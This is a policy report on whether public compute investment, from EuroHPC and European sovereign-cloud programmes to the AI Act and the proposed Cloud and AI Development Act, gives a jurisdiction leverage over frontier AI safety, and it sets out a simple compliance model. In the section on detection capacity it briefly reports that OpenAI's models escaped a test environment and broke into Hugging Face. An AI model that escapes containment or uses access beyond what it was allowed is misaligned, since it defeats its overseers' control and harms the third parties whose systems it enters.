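# Can public compute investment give a jurisdiction real leverage over frontier AI safety?

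## What public compute is and what leverage over AI safety would mean

Public compute is computing capacity that a public body owns, pays for or has a contractual right to allocate. Compute means the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical power. Governments have bought supercomputers for weather forecasting and climate research for decades. More recently they have set up programmes for AI, including the UK's AI Research Resource, the US National AI Research Resource pilot, and new AI work at EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and share supercomputers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, found no agreed model among such programmes. Some serve academics, while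 others aim to help start-ups or a domestic chip industry.

Some public compute investment also aims to influence AI safety. A handful of companies, most of them American, develop the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, known as frontier models. A government that depends on these frontier developers may want a say in their safety practices. These are the testing, security, safeguards, monitoring and incident reporting that developers use to find and limit severe risks, as well as their decisions not to release a model. Publicly owned computers can be very useful to scientists without giving the government this influence.

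### What compute does in a model's life

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Developers need compute at every stage. Before building a model, they run small and medium-sized experiments to learn which designs work. In the final training run, thousands of chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers then train the model further to make it a usable product, test it for abilities and dangers, and serve it to users. Serving the model, called inference, uses little compute per answer but a great deal over billions of answers.

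Headline costs cover the final training run, which accounts for a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the final run's share at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These estimates have wide error bars. They also measure spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments, the final run's share of the computation is probably higher. Even so, a public body that could pay for one final run would still lack the experiments developers use to decide what to run, unless it borrowed the findings from companies ahead of it.

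Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is one firm's own estimate for a single week, but it suggests that a public tester could do useful work with far fewer machines than a developer needs to build a model. However, a country that wanted to replace a foreign model in its hospitals and ministries would need machines to run the substitute every day, even after training ended. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that inference, or running trained models, made up 90% of its AI workload.

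### Why governments see compute as a point of control

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is physical, which makes it detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Officials can find a large AI cluster because it needs a big building, a grid connection and cooling equipment. Such a cluster holds tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts when the paper was written. Whoever possesses the chips can shut others out by cutting the network link or the power. A published algorithm is harder to restrict because people can copy it, and the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Officials can also count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. The supply chain makes compute easier still to govern, since a single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most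 advanced AI chips.

Each of these properties has limits. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Learning that requires the operator to monitor its customers and report on them. Methods for measuring how companies use their chips are also still new. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists compute allocation as one of three figures that developers could publish. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log all its workloads in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour) so that auditors can see how much goes to making models more capable. They concede that logging alone would not stop a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

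A ministry that runs a supercomputer can exclude a developer from that machine but not from anyone else's, and a great deal of capacity lies elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Owning, renting, hosting and controlling supply

Talk of "sovereign" compute tends to run together four arrangements that give a government quite different powers.

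A public body that owns computers decides who uses them and on what terms, as EuroHPC does with the supercomputers it buys and runs. Ownership also protects users from the price rises, espionage and political interference that Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of relying on foreign data centres, although the chips in a European supercomputer may still come from abroad.

Buying time means paying to use someone else's machines. The Ada Lovelace Institute found, for example, that several Chinese cities issue vouchers that cut computing costs by 40–50% for AI start-ups and researchers. Renting is quicker than building, and frontier developers do it too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and rented what it used. A government can attach conditions to a voucher, but it doesn't own the machines. The owner is often a hyperscaler, one of the few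 companies that run cloud data centres at global scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In that case, public money can strengthen the firms on which the country already depends.

A jurisdiction that hosts a private data centre may have no right to use any of its computing capacity. The jurisdiction supplies land, power and permits, and its courts have authority over the building, which could matter in an emergency. Ordinarily, though, the owner decides who uses the chips. The owner need not be a frontier developer's usual cloud partner. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

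Control over the supply of chips gives the most far-reaching leverage, and very few states have it. The United States can use export controls to deny advanced chips to foreign buyers because of its companies' place in the supply chain. Buying finished chips does not give a government that power, however many it buys.

### The EU AI Act and its compute threshold

A jurisdiction can also influence safety through law, and the EU's AI Act is the leading attempt to do so with developers mostly based elsewhere. The Act places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk"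 must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The law presumes systemic risk once training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model, exceeds 10^25. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

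The threshold is a rough measure. The European Commission's *Article 51* allows the Commission to designate models below it and requires the Commission to change it when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would soon pass. It was still unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. A jurisdiction may therefore want weaker rules if it has its own developers to protect.

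The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require risk mitigation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the Commission describes technical dialogue as the Office's preferred first step. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. None of these powers depends on the EU owning compute. The Act uses the number of computing operations as a yardstick, and counts them the same way whether they run inside or outside the EU.

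### Leverage as a changed practice

Leverage is the ability to make a developer change its safety practices from what they would otherwise have been. A signed code of conduct or early access to a model may accompany leverage, but if the developer would have run the same tests and released on the same date anyway, officials have gained only information or standing. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice that spells out the AI Act's duties, but the signatures don't show how much of the code the firms were already following.

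*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar test from the study of institutions. It separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, which different parties hold in AI today. It treats the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anybody had to stop anything, as the most informative measure of control. Public compute adds to a government's ability to build and perhaps to its ability to check, but the authority to stop has to come from a law or a contract.

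Such changes are hard to observe because companies seldom describe the release they would otherwise have made. Usable evidence would be a delay, an added safeguard, or a test that a company ran after first declining to.

### A simple model of when developers comply

A simple model helps separate the ways compute might matter. It assumes that both sides measure their gains and losses in money, and it leaves out conviction, partial compliance and the developer's home government.

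Suppose a government requires a safety practice that a developer would not otherwise adopt. The developer can comply at cost c. It can stay in the market and evade the requirement at an expected cost of q × f, where q is the chance of detection and f is the penalty. Or it can leave the market at cost m, mostly the profit it would have made there. It chooses the cheapest option, so it complies when c is less than both q × f and m.

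The government has a choice to make as well. Enforcement avoids harm worth B, but brings a chance p that the developer withdraws. Withdrawal would cost the country a model worth L, less the value F of its fallback, meaning whatever people there could still use. The government enforces when

B > p × (L − F)

In an invented example, a developer turns over €20 billion a year, so a 3% fine is €600 million. Complying would cost it €100 million, and leaving the jurisdiction would cost €2 billion. If the regulator has a 10% chance of catching evasion, the expected penalty is €60 million and the developer evades. At 25%, the expected penalty is €150 million and the developer complies. The threshold is the cost of complying divided by the fine (c/f), or about 17%. The regulator could also leave detection at 10% and give compliant firms a benefit worth more than €40 million, which would bring the net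 cost of complying below €60 million.

Suppose enforcement would bring the government a benefit (B) of €300 million but carry a 20% chance (p) of a €2 billion loss (L). With no fallback, the expected loss is €400 million, which exceeds the benefit, so the government doesn't enforce. A fallback worth €1 billion halves the expected loss to €200 million and makes enforcement worthwhile. The government breaks even with a fallback worth €500 million.

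This developer would never leave, since leaving costs twenty times as much as complying. The 20% represents the government's doubt about whether it would. Officials cannot see c or m, and a firm that dislikes a rule has reason to exaggerate c and understate m.

| Symbol | Meaning | Direct effect of public compute |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of complying | Can lower it, through a subsidy tied to safety conditions |
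| q | Chance of detection | Can raise it, through public testing |
| f | Penalty | None |
| m | Cost of leaving the market | None |
| B | Harm that enforcement avoids | None |
| p | Chance of withdrawal | None |
| L | Loss if the model goes | None |
| F | Value of the fallback | Can raise it, by running a substitute |

The capacity to detect AI safety failures is currently limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's own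 engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but missed its wider significance until an audit in July. More compute would let public testers run longer and harder tests, but it would not give them the staff or the access to the model.

A subsidy lowers c only for a firm that wants it. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists safety requirements among the conditions that public programmes attach to computing time, though the most common conditions are open publication and particular licences. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. The €40 million benefit in the example would be less than a thousandth of that, which might not justify moving work onto unfamiliar machines. A small developer short of chips could well find the move worthwhile.

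A fallback affects the government's willingness to enforce but does little to change the developer's calculation, unless customers move to the public substitute before any dispute arises. In that case the market is worth less to the foreign developer, so m falls and leaving becomes easier. Otherwise m depends on what people and businesses in the jurisdiction pay for the developer's products, which public compute does not increase.

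### Two rival claims

Supporters of public investment often argue that compute gives a jurisdiction influence over developers. In the model's terms, they expect public compute to raise q or F, or lower c, enough to change what a developer does. Evidence for this claim would be cases in which a developer changed a test, a safeguard or a release because a public body had compute the developer wanted, or used its compute to find something the developer had missed.

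Some sceptics argue that a jurisdiction without frontier models of its own cannot change how frontier developers behave. They say it has too much to lose if the developers withdraw (a high L and a low F) and too little expertise to detect violations (a low q), so developers follow its rules only when they would have behaved that way anyway. One clear case of a frontier developer changing its practice because of such a jurisdiction's law would refute this claim. Even many such cases might not refute the weaker claim that lagging governments enforce their rules less often and more timidly.

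Both claims may be wrong. They attribute a government's power to its technical capacity and give little weight to m, the money a developer earns from people who live under the rules.

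## European attempts to build a sovereign cloud

A sovereign cloud is a rented computing service meant to be free of control by foreign companies or foreign law. European governments have been trying to create one since about 2011, well before frontier AI existed, mostly to protect data. US law can require American companies to hand over data they control even when it is stored in Europe. Critics first pointed to the Patriot Act of 2001 and now also cite the CLOUD Act of 2018. According to a policy note from Université Laval in Quebec, cloud services can make data subject to such laws, unlike traditional local hosting.

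A cloud has several layers, which different companies may supply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) distinguishes infrastructure (processing, storage and networks), platforms on which customers build and run their own programs, and finished applications such as office software. A European company can own the building and the servers while an American one writes the software that runs on them. Much of the argument since 2020 has been about whether such a cloud counts as sovereign.

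### Andromède

France's Andromède programme was the first large attempt. In *Question écrite n° 119124*, a written question to the government, the deputy Jean-Christophe Lagarde described a plan for a single company formed by the telecoms operator Orange, the defence group Thales and the software firm Dassault Systèmes. The state would put in €135 million, alongside a further €150 million. The company would compete with Amazon, Microsoft and other American suppliers, and keep French data out of reach of the Patriot Act. Its intended customers were ministries and businesses, which would save money by sharing servers.

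The companies could not agree, so the state divided its money between two competing ventures in 2012. Orange and Thales formed Cloudwatt, while the telecoms operator SFR and the computer maker Bull formed Numergy. According to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*, the private partners committed €150 million to each venture on top of the state's contribution. *Sovereign cloud should it be a matter of state*, a blog post by another cloud provider, Cloud Temple, puts the state's contribution at €75 million per venture. These figures are consistent with the state's one-third stake in Cloudwatt.

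Cloudwatt and Numergy had promised combined sales of nearly €1 billion by 2017. According to Cloud Temple, Cloudwatt had sales of only €2 million in 2014, after a net loss of €29 million the year before. Numergy had sales of €6 million, mostly to its own shareholder SFR.

In March 2015 Orange bought out the state and Thales and absorbed Cloudwatt into its business-services arm. *L'Etat annonce l'acquisition par Orange de sa participation dans Cloudwatt* (2015), a government press release from the Direction générale des entreprises and the Commissariat général à l'investissement, presented the sale as the start of a second phase, after a first phase that had produced a capable computing service. The state also promised to keep supporting Numergy, but SFR later took it over. Orange closed Cloudwatt in early 2020.

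The immediate cause of failure was a lack of customers. The sales figures imply that ministries bought no more than a few million euros' worth of services in 2014. The state had paid for capacity without committing its own departments to use it. Splitting the programme between two small firms made matters worse, because each had to build the same software and find the same customers while Amazon was already selling worldwide and cutting its prices. Université Laval recommends that the state work with national partners that have recognised expertise, which would help improve the service but would not bring in the missing customers.

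### Gaia-X

Germany started the next attempt in October 2019, when its economy minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X, a plan for a European data infrastructure that many people expected to rival the hyperscalers. France joined in 2020. The two governments backed a non-profit association in Brussels, founded by 22 French and German companies and research bodies, to write common technical rules. With shared rules, a customer could combine services from several smaller European providers and switch between them, so the providers together might offer a range that none could offer alone. The association owns no data centres and sells no computing time.

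Amazon, Microsoft and Google soon joined Gaia-X. The association reserved its board seats for organisations headquartered in Europe, but the American companies could join the working groups that drafted the rules. Supporters argued that a standard would not spread if the largest suppliers ignored it. Opponents replied that those suppliers had an incentive to delay or weaken a scheme meant to help customers leave them. Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, left in late 2021 for roughly that reason.

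Gaia-X settled the disagreement with graded labels. They all certify that a service meets rules on data protection, security, transparency and portability, but only the highest also requires immunity from non-European law, so an American-owned service can qualify for a lower one. Gaia-X now consists of specifications and labels, with "clearing houses" that check providers' declarations against them. Some industry data-sharing networks, such as the car industry's Catena-X, draw on the specifications. In June 2026 the association welcomed new EU legislation as a step towards strategic autonomy, according to Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

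### The certification dispute

A label matters more when public buyers have to require it, so the debate shifted to the EU's planned cybersecurity certificate for cloud services (EUCS). The EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft in December 2020. France wanted the certificate's top level to require European headquarters and protection from foreign law, as its national scheme, SecNumCloud, has done since 2022. SecNumCloud limits any single non-European shareholder to 24% of a provider and all such shareholders together to 39%.

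The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the governments that objected. They feared higher prices, fewer services to choose from and a trade dispute with the United States, and some argued that an owner's nationality is a poor guide to how well a system resists hackers. A draft in March 2024 dropped the ownership requirements. Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange were among the companies that then asked for them to be restored, and the scheme stalled.

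The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law, reports that EUCS was still unfinished in June 2026. The proposal would take sovereignty out of the certificate. The Commission now says that cybersecurity certification suits technical criteria but not concerns about foreign control. This concedes the objectors' point about what a security certificate can measure, while the proposal gives France a separate way to pursue its aim.

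### American technology under local control

French and German companies had meanwhile found a compromise that didn't need EU agreement, which was to license a hyperscaler's software and run it themselves. Orange and the consultancy Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud and office software to French public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Thales controls S3NS, which runs its service on Google's cloud technology, and Google holds a minority stake. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, is intended to provide Microsoft services to Germany's public administration.

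In these arrangements the local company controls the data centre, employs the administrators and inspects software updates before installing them, so Google should be unable to hand over a customer's files even if a US court orders it to. An ordinary Microsoft or Google service hosted in Europe lacks this protection. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a senior legal executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval.

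S3NS obtained SecNumCloud status in December 2025, so a licensed cloud can satisfy the strictest national rules on ownership. It protects less well against a cut in supply, because the software still comes from the United States. If Washington stopped the updates, the service could run for a while but would gradually accumulate security holes. Licensed clouds also send part of their revenue to the hyperscalers, and they give European customers a safer way to keep using American technology and less reason to replace it.

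### What happened to market shares

The Commission reports that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. Three non-EU hyperscalers hold more than 70%. *For Approval*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's spring 2026 notice to members, puts the European share below 13%. The alliance represents smaller technology firms that would gain from a preference for European suppliers, and it may define the market differently, so its lower figure is weak evidence of a further fall.

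Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud market, estimated in 2025 that European providers' revenue had roughly tripled since 2017 while the whole market had grown about sixfold. On those figures, their market share roughly halved, which is close to the fall the Commission describes.

Market share is an imperfect measure of the sovereign cloud programmes' success. Nobody knows what the share would have been without them, and statisticians could count S3NS as a European provider even though it depends on Google. But Andromède and Gaia-X both aimed to reduce reliance on American suppliers, and the figures show no sign that they did so across the market as a whole.

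### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, or CADA, on 3 June 2026. National governments had asked in December 2025 for common criteria for sovereign clouds. The proposal is meant to increase the supply of computing capacity in Europe and the demand for European services.

On the supply side, it aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which would require growth of about 17–25% a year. Each country where companies are adding data-centre capacity would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone". Authorities would carry out the main assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a single baseline permit. Operators would then need further permits only for anything the baseline did not cover, and the procedure could take no more than 12 months.

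These rules do not require the data centres to be European-owned. Connect Europe (2026), a position paper from the association of large European telecoms operators, supports the law but warns that a few big companies could crowd smaller ones out of the zones. If hyperscalers build most of the new capacity, Europe could meet the target while its own providers' share stays at 15%. Europe would then host more machines without gaining the right to decide who uses them.

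On the demand side, CADA sorts cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". Each level includes every criterion of the levels below it. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), an analysis for the think tank Open Future, examines how far each level excludes foreign suppliers.

| Level | How a provider qualifies | What the level excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-assessment, which a national authority reviews unless the provider is a small or medium-sized firm | Services that miss the basic criteria; American ownership is no bar |
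| 2 | Independent audit | Services that fail stricter criteria, though Irion finds room for "sovereign" clouds involving US hyperscalers |
| 3 | Independent audit | Providers under non-EU control, unless the Commission has approved the controlling country |
| 4 | Independent audit | Everything that level 3 excludes, without the exception for approved countries |

Providers would pay for their own audits and submit them for review every year. A national authority would assess the evidence, and authorities in other countries could object before recognition took effect across the EU. If the authorities could not agree, the Commission would decide.

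The Commission could approve a country for level 3 only if it found, among other things, that the country's laws cannot force a provider to disrupt service or enforce foreign sanctions against European customers. The country would also need to have an open cloud market and give EU providers equivalent access to public contracts. The United States would struggle to meet the first condition while its sanctions and export-control laws stand. Irion is still concerned that the decision rests with the Commission, which is exposed to geopolitical pressure, and recommends a public consultation before any approval.

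All public bodies would have to buy services of at least level 1. Each government would assess which public activities matter to "public order", and those activities could use only services at levels 2 to 4. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory for some. Irion calculates that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1, and concludes that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious but spare the US* makes a similar point in its title.

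Andromède supplied capital without guaranteed customers, whereas CADA would create customers through procurement rules, joint purchasing and award criteria that favour European added value. CADA brings little new money, and its research initiatives "may be supported" by existing EU programmes. *Cloud and AI Development Act*, an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, calls for the EU to secure the financing instead of assuming it. The Commission plans 25 posts to administer the law, 15 of them filled by moving existing staff.

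Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree to the proposal. Parliament presented a report on it in November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Governments discussing cloud and AI legislation increasingly agree on favouring European services over foreign ones in "certain instances", according to MLex's *EU countries finding growing consensus on cloud sovereignty*. This is a change from the stalemate over EUCS, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is when European services should be favoured.

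### How much insulation is possible

The Commission bases its case on two risks of dependence: foreign law can expose European data, and a foreign government or company can interrupt a service. It also argues that a shortage of data centres drives European firms to foreign hyperscalers, and that differing national rules stop European providers from growing beyond their home markets. If a single assessment were recognised across the EU, a small Dutch or Spanish provider could sell to every ministry in the Union.

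Foreign suppliers see the law as a trade barrier. Peters (2026) calls it discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. The charge has some merit at levels 3 and 4, where the nationality of the controlling company counts, but is much weaker at level 1, which would cover most public activity.

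A more basic objection is that Europe cannot fully insulate itself at any level. The assessment of technological dependence covers software but explicitly excludes hardware, and Europe does not make the most advanced AI chips. Irion considers this exclusion a flaw, since software and hardware depend on each other, and recommends extending the criteria to critical components. Loose criteria admit the hyperscalers, but requiring European AI chips might exclude every large AI service.

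Partial protection can still be worth having. A foreign company can suspend a cloud account within hours, whereas a chip already installed in a European data centre will normally keep working after an export ban. Leaving out hardware is defensible if the aim is to survive a sudden interruption, but harder to defend over several years, as chips wear out and newer models need better ones. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the Commission's research centre defines digital sovereignty as strategic independence combined with openness to global networks, which is a more modest goal than self-sufficiency.

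### Requirements about model safety

These programmes deal with who can read data, who owns a supplier and who could switch a service off. None of them made the safety of an AI model a condition of funding, labelling or certification. The omission is unsurprising for Andromède, since nobody sold general-purpose AI models in 2012. Gaia-X's labels, SecNumCloud and the EUCS drafts cover the cloud service and do not require a developer to test its model or delay a release. Their security rules help AI safety somewhat, because a model is harder to steal from a well-protected data centre.

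If a ministry buys remote access to a chatbot, the proposed CADA treats that access as a cloud service, so its delivery must meet the required assurance level. The definition excludes the AI system itself and its underlying model. A frontier developer might therefore have to offer its product through a European-controlled cloud to keep a ministry as a customer, but it could do so without changing its safety practices. Irion finds rules about AI in the criteria for the assurance levels, but they restrict how companies from outside the EU use certain data for training.

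The Commission leaves safety to the AI Act, which it notes does not cover sovereignty. Future of Privacy Forum's *CADA* suggests that governments may more readily accept the new law's promotion of AI because safety rules already exist. This division avoids giving developers overlapping duties. It also means that the sovereignty levels would give the EU no new way to change how a model is tested.

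Another part of CADA offers a more natural place for a safety condition. The Commission could recognise "frontier AI priority projects", which would receive public computing time. The EU would at least match what member states contribute, as far as its share of EuroHPC supercomputer time allows. Article 8 sets three criteria: the project must be pioneering and scale up frontier AI, an eligible legal entity must run it with at least three member states taking part, and those states must pool computing time and other resources. It does not require safety testing, incident reporting or secure storage of the finished model. The preamble mentions safety standards as a reason for Europe to build its own frontier AI, and a separate provision supports research into ways of testing AI agents, but neither places a duty on the projects that receive computing time. Parliament and the Council could still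 add a safety criterion to Article 8, which would bind European consortia that want public computing time but not American developers that don't need it.

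## Publicly owned supercomputers in Europe and the models trained on them

CADA would give frontier AI projects public computing time from EuroHPC, which the EU and a group of European states founded in 2018, mainly to serve science. According to *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of official slides, EuroHPC's board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members. The private members are associations for the supercomputing, data and quantum industries.

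### Who pays and who gets the hours

First, a country or group of countries offers to host a supercomputer and pay part of the cost. The board chooses a host, EuroHPC buys the computer, and a national computing centre installs and runs it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the EU's contribution at up to €4.12 billion and requires the participating states to contribute at least as much. According to the slides, total investment in supercomputers and AI factories is about €10 billion for 2021–2027. An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputing site with AI processors and support staff for researchers and companies.

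A single site can have many funders. Italy's AI factory, IT4LIA, has a budget of €430 million. Cineca (2026), the university consortium that runs the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, lists contributions from EuroHPC, Italy's research ministry and cybersecurity agency, the Emilia-Romagna region and several research bodies.

The funders then divide the computing time. According to CNR, Italy's national research council, the EU's share is 35% on petascale machines, which perform at least 10^15 calculations a second, and up to 50% on pre-exascale machines, which come close to 10^18. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share to users across Europe, and the host country or countries allocate the rest. On Leonardo, for example, researchers can also apply through two Italian schemes, and companies can pay for time under contract. The EU could therefore attach safety conditions to its own share, but it would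 need the host's agreement to apply them to a whole machine.

### How users apply and what they receive

Companies apply online through one of three routes for industrial AI. Scientists have separate routes with longer reviews. IT4Innovations (2025), the Czech centre that hosts the Karolina supercomputer, published the size of the AI grants. Most are measured in GPU-hours, but the grants for science and EU projects are measured in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour on a whole server, which usually holds four AI chips on EuroHPC's largest AI machines.

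| Route | Intended users | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms with some experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Industrial AI projects with high expected impact | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| AI for science and EU projects | Researchers and EU-funded teams | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 1 month after a cut-off date |
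| Regular | Large scientific computations | Varies | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | The largest scientific computations | Varies | 6 months |

The times in the table are EuroHPC's stated review periods, not measured averages. The fast routes skip most of the review. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking checks Playground proposals only for eligibility and technical fit, in the order they arrive.

The smaller grants suit a firm that wants to adapt or test a model rather than build one from scratch. A Playground grant is enough to run about seven chips continuously for one month, the largest Fast Lane grant about 23 chips for three months, and the largest Large Scale grant about 270 chips for a year.

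A rough calculation shows what the largest of these grants could train. Leonardo's AI chips perform about 3 × 10^14 operations a second at best, and training typically achieves around 40% of that, or 1.2 × 10^14. Multiplying by the seconds in an hour and by the hours in the grant gives

(1.2 × 10^14) × 3,600 × (2.4 × 10^6) ≈ 10^24 operations

This is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. JUPITER, Germany's EuroHPC machine, has newer chips that are roughly three times as fast, but the grant would still fall well short there.

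Users who apply through EuroHPC's calls pay nothing. In return, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, they generally agree to acknowledge the machine in publications, contribute to events that publicise results, and submit a final report. Individual calls can add further terms.

### What is running and what is still to come

LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy entered service in 2022, and MareNostrum 5 in Spain followed at the end of 2023. JUPITER is Europe's first exascale machine, meaning it can perform more than 10^18 calculations a second. EuroHPC signed the main contract for it in October 2023, and it reached full capacity in November 2025. France's Alice Recoque is the second exascale project. EuroHPC signed the hosting agreement in June 2024 and opened the call for suppliers that September. EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (December 2025) described Alice Recoque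 as "already underway".

Official counts do not clearly separate the supercomputers EuroHPC has bought from those people can use. In December 2025, EuroHPC said it had procured 12. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) described 12 as "deployed", including Alice Recoque. Based on a map in the March 2026 slides, the 12 probably include nine that were working by the end of 2025: LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5, JUPITER and five smaller machines in Slovenia, Czechia, Bulgaria, Portugal and Luxembourg. The other three are probably Alice Recoque, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden. The map marks unfinished systems with labels such as "Loading", "Acceptance" and "Contract signed", and lists three more, in Ireland, Hungary and Italy, as in preparation.

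The AI factories are less complete than the supercomputers. EuroHPC has selected 19 of them and 13 antennas, national support centres that connect users to an AI factory elsewhere. According to the slides, both would start work gradually during 2026, and 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade would together increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. But in January 2026 the factories in Stuttgart and Linköping were still buying their new machines, and those in Poznań and Vienna were preparing to. In July EuroHPC was still overseeing the "implementation" of all 19.

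Several AI factories use existing machines, so they can start helping companies before their own computers arrive. Raising capacity depends on the new hardware, which has been slower to come. Cineca expected IT4LIA's system to join Leonardo at the start of 2026, but in March the slides showed one Italian upgrade not yet finished and another Italian machine in preparation.

### The scientific record

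EuroHPC's first purpose was science, and its scientific results are strong. In its first five years of autonomous operation, it awarded more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. On JUPITER, a team used the ICON climate model to simulate the whole Earth system at a resolution of about one kilometre. The simulation tracked energy, water and carbon through the atmosphere, ocean and land, and won the Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, a leading award in scientific computing. Two other projects that used EuroHPC machines, one simulating climate and one modelling fluids, were shortlisted for Gordon Bell prizes.

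The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) is also favourable. It reports that the EU's share of computing power in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, rose from 12% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2024, and that total EU capacity on the list grew almost sixteenfold. These figures overstate EuroHPC's contribution because they count every listed machine in the EU. The TOP500 also leaves out computers whose owners do not submit results, and companies with large AI clusters often do not submit them.

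The Commission helps to run the programme it was assessing, but it drew on an outside study and recorded some weaknesses. According to the study, it was too early to measure the effects of most EuroHPC research projects because they had not finished. The Commission also described Europe as totally dependent on American high-end processors. EuroHPC funds European alternatives, including the Rhea processor intended for part of JUPITER, but JUPITER's AI chips come from the American company Nvidia.

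### Delays, unused capacity and small firms

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies' spending, found EuroHPC's 2024 accounts reliable and its payments legal, but criticised the pace of its spending. EuroHPC postponed or cancelled planned investments to pay for the first AI factories. In December 2024 it chose seven sites and awarded them about €765 million. It committed only 22% of its 2024 budget for investments under Digital Europe, the EU programme that funds most of its machines, down from 89% in 2023.

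By the end of 2024, the EU had provided 29% of its target contribution for the 2021–2027 budget period, and the participating states had provided 5% of theirs. The states' figure understates their contribution because it omits money they paid directly to contractors and grant recipients. Fourteen of the 39 extra posts that the Commission had granted EuroHPC in 2021 were vacant, although EuroHPC needed them to manage around €7 billion. It had also paid advances to a supplier in financial difficulty, and estimated that up to €88.4 million could be at risk.

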